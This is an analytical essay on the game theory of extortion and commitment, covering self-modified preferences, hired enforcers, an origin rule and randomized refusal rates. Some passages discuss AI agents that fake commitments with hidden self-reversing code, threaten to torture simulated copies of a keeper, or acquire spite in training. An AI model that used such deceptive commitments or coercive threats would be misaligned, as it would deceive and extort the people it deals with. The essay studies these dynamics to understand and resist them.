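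Software agents might be able to supply this evidence fairly easily. Miller and colleagues suggest that agents could show each other their code, or submit it to a program that reports their utility functions and nothing else. Bob would learn from such a report that Alice's spite is 0.08, but not that it was 0 last week. He could also infer less than usual from her past behaviour. If she were an ordinary person, it would reassure him that she had never ruined a deaf man, but it wouldn't if she could have rewritten herself that morning. An agent that can rewrite itself also has less to lose by ruining its reputation, because it can make itself trustworthy again whenever it needs to.

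Alice could also make a real change and secretly arrange for it to wear off. If her hatred disappeared an hour after Bob's deadline, and she could put off pressing until then, she would collect the money if Bob paid and save $500 by not pressing if he refused. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine that hides a virus near its own code for this purpose. The reversal has to be involuntary, because the changed machine doesn't want its old goals back. Miller and colleagues expect it to spend resources searching for anything its former self may have planted. Other agents will also suspect a hidden reversal, which makes even an honest change less convincing.

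The worst case is a real change that the other side mistakes for a bluff. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann considers this for targets. He thinks it is particularly dangerous if a target really adopts a new goal but the threatener takes it for a ruse. If a threatener has really come to want the harm but the target doesn't believe it, the threatener will carry out the harm.

Since Alice needs Bob to see what she has become, he might refuse to look. In the early forum discussion about an AI that threatens to torture copies of its keeper, one participant asked why anyone would bother to verify a commitment when they would be better off if the other side couldn't make one. Someone replied that the AI had already committed itself to carrying out the threat whether or not anyone inspected its code. The first participant asked how he could have learned that without inspecting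 the code.

Nobody answered this very well, but Schelling had explained why the timing matters. Being stubborn, incredulous or out of town can prevent a threat, but only if the threatener knows about it before she commits herself. So if Alice knows in advance that Bob never examines anyone's motives, she has no reason to acquire new ones. But if she has already acquired them, not examining them will cost him $10,000.

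### Sending someone else

Most people can't rewrite their preferences, but they can hire someone who already wants to carry out the threat. Schelling suggests handing the threat over to an agent whose salary depends on carrying it out and who bears none of the further losses. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he mentions "the use of thugs and sadists for the collection of extortion" as a common way to make a threat credible when the threatener would find it distasteful or unprofitable to carry out.

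Suppose Alice gives the button to a collector who mildly enjoys ruining people. Ruining Bob is worth $20 to him, and Alice will cover the $500 if he presses. She also promises him $50 if he brings back Bob's money and leaves Bob alone. If Bob refuses to pay, the collector presses, because the $20 worth of enjoyment is better than nothing. If Bob pays, the collector takes the $50 and Alice keeps $950.

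Alice wants to hire a sadist who enjoys harming Bob just enough to go through with it. If ruining Bob were worth $800 to the sadist, she would have to pay him a bonus of more than $800 not to do it, which would leave her less than $200. Schelling gives a numerical example with a similar structure, in which a player gives up his move and some of his winnings to a third party and still ends up with 3 instead of 1.

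By the collector's preferences, the demand meets neither the costly-execution test nor the no-influence test, because he would happily press the button at Alice's expense even on someone who couldn't hear the threat. By Alice's preferences, it meets all three tests. Both sets of preferences now exist at the same time, in two people. Alice still regards Bob's ruin as a waste of $500 and could call it off if Bob could reach her, but she will probably make sure that he can't. Schelling sees a similar advantage in using a debt-collection agency, since the firm that hires it is no longer available to hear the debtor's pleas.

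A delegate doesn't have to be a person. Alice could wire the button to a clock that presses it at noon unless Bob's payment has arrived. The clock has no preferences, so we can apply the tests only to Alice, and they give the usual verdict of extortion. The program in Mechanical Blackmail is this simple kind of delegate. The hard case, between the clock and the collector, is an agent that Alice builds with preferences she chooses and no power to back down. We can describe this agent as her device or as a sincere threatener in its own right.

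*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists threats and extortion among the dangers of AI agents being able to commit themselves, and lists limiting that ability as a possible remedy. Such limits would restrain an agent that Alice had built to be unable to back down, but would do less to restrain one that doesn't want to back down.

Alice hired the sadist to frighten Bob because he already enjoyed ruining people. Nobody gave him that taste for the purpose, so a rule based on how the threatener's preference arose has to cover choosing someone who already has the preference, as well as creating it.

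### Learning to love the button

The disvalue test has worked so far because the Alice who hates Bob wouldn't press the button if he didn't mind. But if she can choose her own preferences, she can avoid this test too by learning to love pressing the button for its own sake. Suppose pressing it becomes worth $800 to her, whatever it does to Bob and however he feels about it.

| What Alice gives herself | Pressing after a refusal | Backing down | Tests met by her new preferences |
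|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$500 | $0 | All three |
| Pain at backing down | −$500 | −$600 | All three |
| Spite of 0.08 towards Bob | +$300 | $0 | Disvalue only |
| Love of pressing the button | +$300 | $0 | None |

Judged by her old preferences, the last column would read "all three" in every row. The last Alice's reason for pressing has nothing to do with Bob's feelings, but she learned to enjoy pressing only because of them. Of everything she could have learned to enjoy, she chose the thing that would cost him $10,000. Similarly, the builder of the interstellar highway could deliberately develop a sincere liking for the route through the inhabited planet, then offer to go around the planet for a fee.

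Alice has to set this preference more carefully than she would spite. She will accept no less than the value she places on pressing minus $500, so to sincerely demand $1,000 she must value pressing at $1,500. If she values it at more than $10,500, Bob doesn't own enough to buy her off and she ruins him. A spiteful Alice can't make that mistake, because she also enjoys the payment.

The Alice who loves the button is no different in her present preferences from the neighbour who loves loud music. Suppose the other neighbour, who makes noise only to be paid for stopping, takes a course in music appreciation until an evening of loud music is worth $6 to him. He then asks for $10 as sincerely as the real enthusiast, and any test based only on present preferences will give the same result for both men.

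Bob could respond by changing himself. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could publicly make itself strongly averse to giving in to blackmail, so that blackmailers would leave it alone. But they admit that blackmail is hard to define. An opponent who holds out for $80 of the $100 seems close to a blackmailer, one who asks for $50 seems reasonable, and a barista who won't hand over a latte for less than $3.95 is making an ordinary sale. Bob needs a definition before he can build the aversion. If he applies the disvalue test to people's present preferences, he will refuse the Alice who hates him and pay the Alice who loves the button.

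Another forum writer's story about castaways suggests acting earlier. One castaway implants a machine in her brain that makes her carry out every threat, then announces that she will burn the coconut trees unless the others do her share of the gathering. They give in. Another castaway eventually decides that on the day they landed he should have implanted a machine himself and promised to burn the trees if anybody else installed one. He would have made his threat before there was any demand to classify. His threat would also have met all three tests for extortion, since he would starve along with everyone else.

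## Judging a threatener by how its preference arose

Tests based on present preferences can't distinguish an Alice who has made herself hate Bob from one who has always hated him, so an obvious remedy is to ask where the preference came from.

In an online exchange about blackmail, a commenter proposed judging a threatener by how its preference arose. Somebody had asked what separates a blackmailer from an honest bargainer who offers, for a fee, to rescue people from another agent's trap. Another participant suggested refusing the bargainer if its values resembled those of the agent that set the trap, since paying it would encourage more traps. The commenter thought this was a good heuristic but based the distinction on "how that honest agent came to be". The commenter would bribe a torturer to stop if he "just happened to evolve that way", say through competitive social instincts and a few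 mutations for psychopathy, but would refuse if somebody had created or altered an identical torturer to influence others.

The commenter said that ideally you would trace every decision, by every agent involved, that led to the situation. That is usually too much work, so the commenter offered an approximation, called the origin rule here. Under this rule, you treat an agent with an engineered preference as if the agent that produced the preference were making the threat.

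Mikhail Samin (2024), in *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, reached a similar rule by amending the costly-execution test. He says that someone who acts in their own interests, and not to make you do something, isn't threatening you, unless an earlier agent who wouldn't have wanted the harm turned itself into that person to make you act. So a tenant should pay rent to a landlord who would otherwise evict him to let the flat to somebody else, provided the tenant is sure that the landlord hasn't modified himself to make it look this way.

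The two versions can give different answers about an Alice who only strengthens a hatred she already has. Suppose her spite starts at 0.08, and she raises it to 0.17 so that $1,000 becomes roughly the least she will accept. The earlier Alice already wanted to press the button, so Samin's exception, read literally, doesn't cover her. Under the origin rule, Bob should treat her as the earlier Alice, who would have settled for $278, and refuse to pay more than that.

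### Why the maker's decision matters

Once Alice has altered herself, Bob can't change what she wants. But she based her decision to alter herself on how she predicted he would respond, so that decision depended on his policy.

As in Mechanical Blackmail, Bob therefore does better with a policy of refusing altered threateners, as long as the old Alice rarely mistakes a refuser for a payer. But an Alice who has always hated him never decided to alter herself. She presses the button whenever he refuses, so each refusal costs him $10,000.

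This argument won't persuade a causal decision theorist facing an agent whose preference is already in place. The old Alice no longer exists, so refusing can't deter her. He might want a reputation for following the origin rule, but if nobody will hear about this encounter, he pays both Alices. Schwarz's complaint about refusing a blackmailer whose letter has already arrived applies at least as strongly here.

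Mistakes are a problem even for people who accept the argument. In the early forum discussion about an AI that threatens to torture copies of its keeper, one participant thought you should give the AI what it wanted in return for stopping if it had started torturing for pleasure, but not if it had started as blackmail. The participant then asked about an AI that had started because it wrongly expected you to give in, or because it thought a small chance of success made the attempt worthwhile. Under the origin rule you still refuse. But if you can also misjudge the AI's motives, some refusals will lead to torture without having deterred anyone.

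### Asking who benefits

One of Samin's readers thought the puzzle had a simpler answer, which depends on whether any agent stands to benefit from your giving in. On this view, an agent that turns itself into something like a rock for one encounter and collects the proceeds afterwards is still an agent. If it sends a minion, the sender is the agent that matters.

This works well for the sadistic collector, whose threat the origin rule, as worded, would not count as extortion. If Bob asks who gets the money, he will find that it goes to Alice.

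But the natural sadist also benefits when Bob pays her, as do the mortgage lender and the neighbour who loves loud music. If Bob refused whenever somebody gained, he would refuse all of them. The question can also fail to identify people it should. Suppose Alice's father trained her from childhood to love pressing the button, so that Bob's money would support her after his death. He is dead when she makes her demand, and the training wasn't her idea. But he would not have trained her if he had expected Bob to refuse. The test should be whether the prospect of payment led somebody to create the danger, even if that person has since died.

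Now suppose the father gave Alice the preference as an experiment in child psychology and had never heard of Bob. He acted deliberately, but not in order to influence anyone, and no policy of Bob's would have stopped him. Her preference then counts as unengineered, and Bob should pay.

A stranger possibility is a maker who only wants Bob to lose money. The same reader considered an agent whose ultimate aim is to impose some loss on you, and which permanently disables itself to do so. The reader took this agent to be either somebody else's minion or a feature of a universe that was hostile from the start. It is simpler to treat Bob's loss as the maker's profit. A policy of refusal then deters the maker if he cares only about extracting the $1,000, but encourages him if he would be even happier to see Bob ruined.

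### Makers who weren't thinking of Bob

Samin holds that it is a threat if the maker changed herself because she expected some possible agents to give way, whether or not she tried to predict you in particular.

But Bob's refusal may not achieve much in such a case. Suppose Alice plans to threaten 100 shopkeepers who each own $10,000. By her old preferences, changing herself is still worthwhile if more than a third of them pay. If 60 would pay, including Bob, she goes ahead even if he refuses. His refusal helps to deter her only if at least 26 of the other 59 refuse as well.

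A logical decision theorist can reply that Bob isn't choosing alone, because shopkeepers who reason as he does will reach the same answer. That is a good reply if there are enough of them. But if most shopkeepers pay out of fear, without reasoning about it, Bob's refusal will ruin him without deterring threateners.

### Makers with more than one motive

Mixed motives are easier to handle. The neighbour in the earlier example takes a course in music appreciation so that he can sincerely demand money for silence. Suppose the course costs him $50, and he expects $30 worth of enjoyment and $40 from Bob. He wouldn't take it for the enjoyment alone, so he would have stayed out of the class if Bob had a policy of refusing to pay. If he instead expects $60 worth of enjoyment, he takes the course whatever Bob does, although he may look forward to the $40 just as much.

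Both men mean to profit from Bob, but expecting a refusal would have deterred only the one who needed Bob's money to justify the fee. So it seems better to ask what the person who created the preference would have done if he had expected no payment than to ask what he intended. This is in effect the no-influence test, applied to creating the preference instead of to the harm.

The answer may also be a matter of degree. The man who would have enrolled anyway might sign up for a second term because of Bob, and so come to value his music at $9 an evening instead of $6. In that case, only the extra $3 is engineered.

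### Identical agents and hidden histories

The strangest consequence of the origin rule is that Bob might pay one woman and let another ruin him, even though they have identical brains, want the same things and will do the same things. People accept something like this elsewhere. You can refuse to buy a stolen bicycle without thinking that it rides any worse for being stolen. But by refusing the bicycle you only miss a bargain, whereas Bob loses everything he owns by refusing to pay.

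He also has to be able to tell the women apart. Suppose he can't, and that for every natural enemy there are k people who would turn themselves into one if it paid. They predict his policy perfectly. Averaged over many people in Bob's position, paying everyone costs $1,000 × (1 + k) per natural enemy, while refusing everyone costs $10,000, because only the natural enemies still turn up. Refusing is therefore better only if k is above 9. If one in twenty of the would-be enemies mistakes a refuser for a payer, refusing costs more and is better only if k is above 18.

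So when histories are hidden, Bob needs to know how common each kind is. Samin suggests resisting dangers some of the time when you can't tell their causes apart.

The way a preference arose may leave evidence. A preference that somebody designed for extortion will probably be recent, suspiciously well matched to the size of the demand, and quick to disappear after payment. Someone whose hatred of Bob arose naturally would have hated him even when he was poor. Alice can fake some of the signs of natural hatred if she knows that Bob will look for them, perhaps by starting to hate him years before he has any money, but $1,000 is a small reward for waiting that long.

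### Vengefulness that nobody designed

The origin rule divides preferences into those that someone created to influence people and those that just happened. Preferences produced by natural selection don't fit well into either group. Nobody intends them, but they can spread because of how other people respond to them.

Anger and vengefulness may have spread in this way. In *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) develop this idea, which they credit mainly to the economist Robert Frank and which the economist Jack Hirshleifer also explored. They apply it to the responder in the Ultimatum Game. A commitment to reject low offers makes her money, even though she loses money if she actually rejects one. One way to be committed is to really prefer both players leaving with nothing to accepting a low offer.

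This is Schelling's argument for feigning or acquiring a desire for revenge, except that selection produces the desire instead of a strategist choosing it. Akdeniz and van Veelen stress that such commitments needn't serve the common good. In the Ultimatum Game, a commitment only helps the person who has it get more of a fixed sum, and commitments that make everyone worse off can also evolve.

Economists study this with the indirect evolutionary approach. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) describes the approach's models as having two timescales. In the short run, people's preferences are fixed, and each person does whatever best satisfies their own preferences given what others do. In the long run, the preferences that bring in the highest material payoffs spread. A preference that makes its holder give up some material payoff can therefore survive if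 its effect on other people's behaviour brings in more than the holder gives up.

To apply this to Alice, suppose there are many Alices, and daughters inherit their mothers' spite. Some have none, and the others have a spite of 0.08 towards anyone like Bob. The Alices without spite leave people alone and earn nothing. If more than a third of the targets pay, the spiteful Alices earn more on average, so their type spreads.

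That is also the threshold for the Alice who changes herself deliberately. Selection leads to the same result as her calculation, although none of the selected Alices has calculated anything. Each was born hating Bob and would explain her hatred by talking about Bob.

As with a deliberate change, the targets must be able to see the preference. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) says that models of evolved spite and reciprocity assume others can at least partly observe what someone wants, which leaves them vulnerable to mimics who display the preference without making the sacrifices it requires. It also cites Friedman and Singh's result that vengefulness may survive if observation is at least somewhat informative. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) reports a common finding that selection weakly favours those who just maximise their own material payoff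 if people meet at random and can't see each other's preferences. It also relays Robson and Samuelson's argument that any successful signal attracts mimics until it stops being informative, possibly in an endless cycle of new signals and new mimics.

### Whether human revenge is for deterrence

Vengeful people often don't seem to care about making others behave, even if vengefulness evolved because it had that effect.

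In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) tested whether people will pay to punish someone who will never find out about it. In their game, two players could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a third. The experimenters multiplied the money, and the third player returned half of it, a quarter or none to one of the two. One of the two, the punisher, could then spend up to 5 francs of his own, and every franc he spent took two from the third player. In some rounds the third player would get a letter about the punishment. In others he would never learn of it, and he couldn't work it out from his payment because he didn't know how much he had started with.

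The 111 punishers, all men, played 54 rounds each, with different partners every time. They punished more when the third player would find out, so they cared about sending a message. But they also often paid for hidden punishment, and bought more of it when the person had returned nothing. They punished less when a computer had chosen the amount to return, so a dislike of ending up with less money can't fully explain the punishment.

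When asked afterwards about their motives, the punishers rated retribution 1.75 on average on a five-point scale and deterrence 3.06. Their deterrence ratings partly matched their behaviour, but their retribution ratings did not. A review that Macé and colleagues quote reports that vengeful people often feel less safe from future harm than others do, and suggests that deterrence may be among the least important of the immediate motives for revenge.

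This is evidence about what people want, but less clear evidence about why they came to want it. Someone who pays for hidden punishment would harm a target he can't influence, so his present preferences fail the no-influence test, as the sadist's do. But he doesn't have to think about deterrence for the commitment theory to be true. A man who stopped to ask whether revenge was worthwhile would be easier to exploit than one who simply wanted it. On that view, hidden punishment is a wasteful side effect of wanting revenge whether or not it deters, like the $500 that Alice, once she had altered herself, would spend on ruining a deaf man. Macé and colleagues also allow that vengefulness may have emerged partly for reasons other than deterrence.

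The dispute matters for the origin rule because the commenter's natural torturer, the one he would bribe, got that way partly through "competitive social instincts". If those instincts spread because our ancestors gave in to people who had them, the natural torturer is more like the artificial one than the commenter's example suggests.

### Spite that arises in training

AI training raises the same question over a much shorter period. A developer rewards some behaviour, training adjusts the model to produce more of it, and the model may acquire motives that nobody chose. Macé and colleagues describe four ways spite could arise like this. The last two columns of the table below show the result for each under two possible readings of "made for influence".

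| How spite arises | Why training produces it | Did anyone intend it to influence others? | Did others' giving in sustain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a commitment device | Other agents comply with one they expect to fight at a loss | No | Yes |
| As a direct route to reward | The developer selects whichever agent scores highest, so harming rivals helps | No | No |
| By learning from people | The examples include people who retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them | No | Depends on why people retaliate |
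| By faulty generalization | A motive that fitted the training tasks extends too far | No | Not necessarily |

These mechanisms are possibilities, not observations of spiteful models, and they can combine. In a toy example from Macé and colleagues, agents in training all cooperate because any lapse would bring severe, permanent retaliation. Other agents' compliance produces a taste for punishment. It also means that nobody ever has to retaliate, so training never penalises an agent for retaliating far too harshly, and the taste stays excessive.

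Suppose Bob meets an agent that acquired its spite as a commitment device. Its training partners gave in to it, but Bob refuses. His refusal affects what future agents want if the developer keeps training on real encounters or selects whichever version brings in the most money, but not if the developer has finished training and won't look at how the agent fares with Bob.

### Photographers who stay in business

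Armstrong complicates his example of the photographer and the adulterous couple by imagining photographers who don't deliberately choose places where such couples meet. The ones who work elsewhere change jobs because they can't make a profit, so only the ones near the couples are left.

Suppose a photographer needs $1,000 a month to stay in business and can sell $900 worth of landscapes. Some photographers happen to like working at the seafront, and others in a park where couples meet. The park photographers would otherwise exhibit all their pictures, including those of couples, but they make another $300 a month by selling some of those to the couples. After a year, the seafront photographers have gone out of business and the park photographers are doing well. None of the park photographers went there for the couples, but they would have gone out of business too if the couples had never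 paid.

### Intended, or sustained by payments?

If "made for influence" means that somebody intended the influence, the couples should pay the photographers, and Bob should pay both the evolved Alice and the spiteful AI. This reading is easy to state, and it fits the fact that none of these threateners has schemed against anyone.

It also leaves an easy way around the rule. Suppose Alice hires 100 collectors at random and each month dismisses the ones who bring in the least. After a while, most of those left may be people who enjoy ruining non-payers, because targets believe their threats. Alice never looked for sadists and may not know why her staff are so effective. She intended to make money from threats, but she selected collectors only by how much they brought in, which favours any preference that frightens people.

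If the phrase means that payments sustain the preference, the rule covers Alice's staff, the photographers and the evolved haters, but it also covers much that few people would call extortion. On Akdeniz and van Veelen's account, a responder's distaste for low offers survives because proposers give in to it. Bob's own disposition to refuse threats may survive because threateners leave him alone. Something similar is true of honesty. In Akdeniz and van Veelen's version of the trust game, one player can hand over 3 euros, which double to 6, and the other chooses how much to return. If the second player would feel bad about keeping it all and is known to return 4, the first player trusts her and both gain. Her conscience also benefits her because of how others respond to it, but nobody has a reason to want it gone.

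How quickly a preference responds to payments matters a great deal, even when the preference is harmful. Human vengefulness presumably took many generations to evolve, and Bob's refusing one vengeful person will not noticeably reduce it in his lifetime, whereas the photographers respond within months. Ao and Wu's model shows how a policy of refusal can affect which preferences survive. People in the model act through AI agents, and some choose an agent that can only cooperate. Selfish people exploit those people, so cooperative preferences become rarer. But if everyone can refuse to deal with users of unrestricted agents, there is an equilibrium in which both kinds of people do equally well and the decline stops. In other equilibria, the selfish still gain even though refusal is possible.

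Another participant in the exchange that produced the origin rule restated it as a question of whether torturers will realise that they can profit from your trades and torture more people as a result. On this version, honest bargainers who are easy to make are just the most likely way for that to happen. *Factors of extortion scenarios* similarly says that successful bargaining, unlike giving in to extortion, doesn't encourage others to harm you.

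The two versions can give different answers if Bob considers only the future effects of his choice, although the participant thought they were the same rule with slightly different assumptions. Suppose a drug gave Alice her hatred, she took the last dose, and nobody will ever hear what Bob does. Paying her will not create more threateners like her, so he seems to have no reason to refuse. But Alice could have worked this out before she took the drug.

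## Choosing a refusal rate by the incentives it creates

Bob could also choose at random between paying a threatener and refusing her, with the odds set so that threatening him isn't worth it. Samin's *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends this for all threats and ultimatums. You work out what the other side would get from fair dealing, and if they demand more, you give in with a probability that makes their average payoff slightly lower than the fair amount.

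### Giving in most of the time

The method comes from Yudkowsky's responder in the Ultimatum Game, who accepts $4 out of $10 slightly less than 5/6 of the time, so that the proposer averages just under $5. If she offers $1, he accepts slightly less than 5/9 of the time. Even a very low offer succeeds more than half the time, but she would do better on average by offering half.

One of Samin's readers had thought of a neater policy, accepting with a probability equal to the share offered. The proposer does best against this policy by offering half, so she can't exploit it either. But the responder accepts $4 only 40% of the time and $1 only 10% of the time, and he rejects half of all fair offers. Samin's rule wastes less because the responder gives in as often as he can without making unfair offers profitable.

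Samin also applies the rule to a version of Chicken with a much worse crash. If one player dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the one who swerves gets −1. If both swerve they get 0 each, and if both dare they get −100 each. A fair arrangement is to toss a coin for who dares, which is worth 2 to each player on average. If the other player has instead committed to daring, you swerve 97% of the time, which gives them an average of 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100, or 1.85, less than they would get from the coin toss.

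The remaining 3% hurts you too. You average about −4, which is worse than the −1 you would get by always swerving but much better than the −100 you would get by never swerving.

Both figures come from the same calculation. If the other side gets Y when you give in, R when you refuse and F from fair dealing, then fair dealing is better for them on average only if you give in with a probability below (F − R)/(Y − R). This limit is 5/6 for the $4 offer and 102/105 for Chicken.

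The rule wastes little only if the two sides have similar ideas of fairness. A responder who thinks he deserves $6 accepts an even split nearly 80% of the time, but one who thinks he deserves $9 accepts it less than 20% of the time. Another of Samin's readers worried that real disputes would often resemble the second case because they are about many things at once. The waste could then be almost as bad as if nobody ever gave in. Samin would let children adjust their idea of fairness after many rejections, but he wouldn't have adults adjust theirs towards anything lopsided when dealing with strangers.

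### What Alice gets from a refusal

To use the rule, Bob needs to know R, the threatener's payoff if Bob refuses. This is easy when Alice doesn't care whether Bob is ruined. R is then −$500, the cost of pressing the button, and Bob must keep his probability of paying below one third.

Now suppose Alice has always hated Bob. Her spite is 0.08, so his payment is worth $1,080 to her and his refusal $300. If fair dealing means she leaves him alone and gets nothing, threatening him makes her better off at any refusal rate, so the formula gives a negative probability, which Bob can't use.

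But fair dealing might instead mean evenly splitting their joint gain from her not pressing. By that standard Bob owes her about $4,950, so her demand for $1,000 is more than fair, and he should pay it every time. Samin would presumably prefer this reading, since he doesn't count harm that people do for their own benefit as a threat. Choosing between these readings is the old problem of the default, which Bob has to solve before he can calculate a rate.

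Samin advises targets who know nothing about the payoffs not to give in, and those who know something to give in rarely enough that they are certain they aren't encouraging threats. For example, if Bob knows only that pressing the button costs Alice at least $200, he can pay up to one time in six. But if she might enjoy pressing it, no rate of paying is low enough for him to be certain, and he could refuse, lose everything and still not deter her.

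### A limit for engineered preferences

The problem is easier if Alice engineered her hatred, because under the origin rule Bob uses the preferences she had before doing so. The following illustration uses Alice and Bob's numbers and assumes that Alice, before the change, can predict how often he pays.

Let k be what it costs her, by her old preferences, to change herself. She bears this cost whatever Bob does. If he pays with probability q, she gains the demand p with that probability, and otherwise she spends c on pressing the button. Her average gain from the whole scheme is

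qp − (1 − q)c − k.

If q is below (c + k)/(p + c), this is negative and the scheme isn't worth starting. With p = 1,000, c = 500 and k = 100, the limit is 600/1,500, or 0.4. If Bob pays 39% of the time, the old Alice can expect to lose $15.

The new Alice would see nothing wrong with the scheme. She values the combination of a 39% chance of payment and a 61% chance of ruining Bob at about $604.

A higher k lets Bob pay more often. If the change cost Alice $1,000, he could pay almost every time, because the money would only cover her expenses. But she might use the same hatred to threaten many people. If she learns to hate shopkeepers in general and threatens 100 of them, the $100 cost comes to $1 per shopkeeper, and the limit on how often Bob can pay falls to about 33%.

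### When Bob can't tell the two apart

Bob's policy can't deter an Alice who has always hated him. If he pays her 40% of the time, he loses 0.4 × $1,000 + 0.6 × $10,000, or $6,400 on average, compared with $1,000 if he always pays. So he would like to pay natural sadists every time and use the lower rate only for people who engineered their hatred.

Suppose he can't tell natural sadists from engineered ones, and that for every natural sadist, n people would engineer the same hatred if it paid. Always paying costs him $1,000 × (1 + n) per natural sadist, as in the earlier comparison with refusing everyone. If he pays just under 40% of the time, only the natural sadist threatens him, and he loses about $6,400 on average. Always paying is cheaper only if n is below 5.4.

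In this example, paying just under 40% of the time is always better than never paying, which costs him $10,000 per natural sadist and deters no additional threateners. Rates between 40% and 100% are also poor choices. At 70%, all the engineered threateners still come, and the 30% he refuses to pay ruin him.

The figure of 5.4 is probably too favourable to paying, because it assumes that threateners keep asking for $1,000. If Bob always paid, they would soon ask for more.

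| Demand | Highest rate that deters engineered threateners | Bob's average loss per natural sadist at that rate | Always paying is cheaper if n is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 40% | $6,400 | 5.4 |
| $2,000 | 24% | $8,080 | 3.0 |
| $4,000 | 13% | $9,200 | 1.3 |
| $8,000 | 7% | $9,859 | 0.2 |

If Bob paid according to the second column, larger demands would succeed less often, but the natural sadist would still gain by demanding more. She doesn't mind a refusal, so a demand for $4,000 is worth about $836 to her on average, while a demand for $1,000 is worth only $612. To discourage her from asking for more, Bob would have to reduce his chance of paying more steeply as demands grow than he needs to for the other threateners.

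Bob also needs a margin for error. At 39%, the old Alice expects to lose only $15, so she might go ahead if she slightly overestimates how often he pays. If threateners' estimates can be 10 percentage points too high, he has to pay less than 30% of the time, and each natural sadist then costs him about $7,300.

### Making the rate believable

The rate deters people only if they know it, and they can't learn it from a single payment or refusal. One reader asked Samin how you could signal such a policy in real life without people accusing you of gambling with lives. Samin suggested publishing statistics on how you had acted in similar situations. Another reader thought you didn't need real dice as long as the other side couldn't predict you, and gave nuclear deterrence as an example. This might be enough for a government, but a shopkeeper who gets only one such demand in his life has no statistics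 to publish.

The employee in *Probabilistic Negotiation*, who rolled a die to decide whether to quit, had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The boss didn't see the roll, and the company didn't think it needed the cryptographic check the employee had offered. A threatener would be less trusting, and Bob would be tempted to cheat, because he would much rather pay $1,000 than accept a roll that ruins him.

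The rate Bob needs also depends on what other people do. *ultimatum game* considers responders who accept $3 out of $10 70% of the time, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average. If more than 1 in 14 responders are "doves" who accept it 90% of the time, a proposer who can't tell them apart earns more on average by offering $3 than $5. The other responders then have to be harsher to make up for the doves. This may be why real people are harsher than Yudkowsky's responder. With the acceptance rates given earlier, a proposer averages $4.74 by offering $4, $3.15 by offering $3, and $1.80 by offering $1.

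The same thing happens to Bob if some of his neighbours always pay. Suppose a quarter of all shopkeepers do, and Alice can't tell which. To keep the average below 40%, the rest have to pay less than 20% of the time. If 40% of shopkeepers always pay, the rest can't deter her even by never paying. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann calls measures against extortion a public good, which everyone would like somebody else to provide. Refusing to pay is one such measure, and an especially burdensome one.

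Bob also has to decide what to do if Alice makes another demand instead of pressing the button. If he has a 40% chance of paying each time, there is a 78% chance that he will have paid by the third demand. So if he refuses once, he has to refuse all her later demands too.

Making a refusal final is harder in ordinary bargaining. A reader of Samin's post proposed that after rejecting an unfair offer, you should consider only fair ones. Samin replied that he could exploit this by first offering you $1 out of $10. You would accept about half the time, and he would offer $5 if you refused, so he would average $7 and you $3. Samin would rather reject all the early offers, explain his policy, and use the dice only on an offer that really is the last. The reader objected that people sometimes have good reasons for a second offer, such as discovering that their alternatives are worse than they thought,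 and didn't see how to allow for this without being exploitable. Bob has less to worry about, because he never wanted a deal with Alice and loses nothing if she can't reopen talks.

### Boulders

Samin would apply his rule even to a player that can't respond to anything, such as a stone with "Threat" written on it. He recommends "responding to actions and ignoring the internals", because then people will throw fewer stones at you. If you gave in to stones more often than to people, people would gain by acting like stones.

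A reader replied that you swerve if a boulder rolls towards your car. You also swerve for an animal too stupid to reason about you. Agents would therefore gain by passing as part of nature, or by never reasoning about other agents in any detail.

Samin answered that he had used "stone" to mean a player with fixed behaviour and known payoffs. He agreed that you should swerve for a boulder if swerving doesn't lead anybody to send more. If agents can turn themselves into animals and you can't tell them from real animals, he would sometimes swerve and sometimes use an "anti-animal gun". Under his version of the origin rule, you also shouldn't swerve for a boulder that somebody made to influence you.

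This seems to conflict with ignoring the internals, since Bob now has to ask where the boulder came from. *ultimatum game* also makes an exception based on origin. You should offer $9 at most 55% of the time to a robot whose code rejects anything below $9 out of $10, if you believe somebody designed it that way. But you shouldn't turn down a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain.

The conflict is smaller if "internals" means only how fixed the other player's behaviour is. Bob can ignore the fact that Alice, having changed herself, can no longer back down, but he has to consider what she wanted before and what she gave up to change, because those facts determine his refusal rate. So he has to consider the choice, if there was one, that made her inflexible.

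The reader's point about disguise remains. As long as Bob swerves for real boulders, a good enough imitation will make him swerve too. Samin's gun works like the 40% rate, because sometimes resisting real animals removes the incentive to imitate them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many animals are imitations. Samin asked for a realistic example in which imitation would be a problem, and someone who has engineered a hatred that looks natural seems a fair candidate.

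His answer to the other half of the objection is that if your way of deciding encourages agents to become more like boulders, you can decide some other way. This works for agents that choose to become simple, but not for one that has always been simple and makes threats out of habit, because your policy never influenced its behaviour. Bob should probably pay such an agent, and it will get more from him than a cleverer agent would.

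### Threateners who ignore the target's policy

Everything so far assumes that Bob fixes his refusal rate and Alice adapts to it. A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk objected under Samin's post that the two are in the same position, since each wants to fix a policy and have the other adapt. Just as Bob can refuse at a certain rate whatever Alice does, to give her a reason not to threaten him, she can threaten him whatever his rate is, to give him a reason to pay.

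A reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* made a similar complaint about the Ultimatum Game. You announce your odds, and the proposer replies that he had already locked in an offer of 20% before he knew who he would be playing. You then have to decide whether to carry out a policy that can no longer change his offer. Samin answers that the timing doesn't matter, and that you should treat a committed proposer like any other because doing otherwise would encourage such commitments. But a stubborn threatener could use the same argument to treat targets who announce refusal rates like any others.

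In the Alice and Bob example, Alice also loses little by ignoring Bob's policy. If he pays 39% of the time and she goes ahead anyway, she loses $15 per threat on average, while he loses $6,490. If her persistence eventually convinced him to pay every time, she would gain $900 per threat. If he never paid, she would lose $600 per threat. So a payment rate just below the limit deters an Alice who goes by her expected return on each threat, but an Alice who is trying to wear him down loses very little. Bob can increase her losses by paying less often, though he then does worse against natural sadists.

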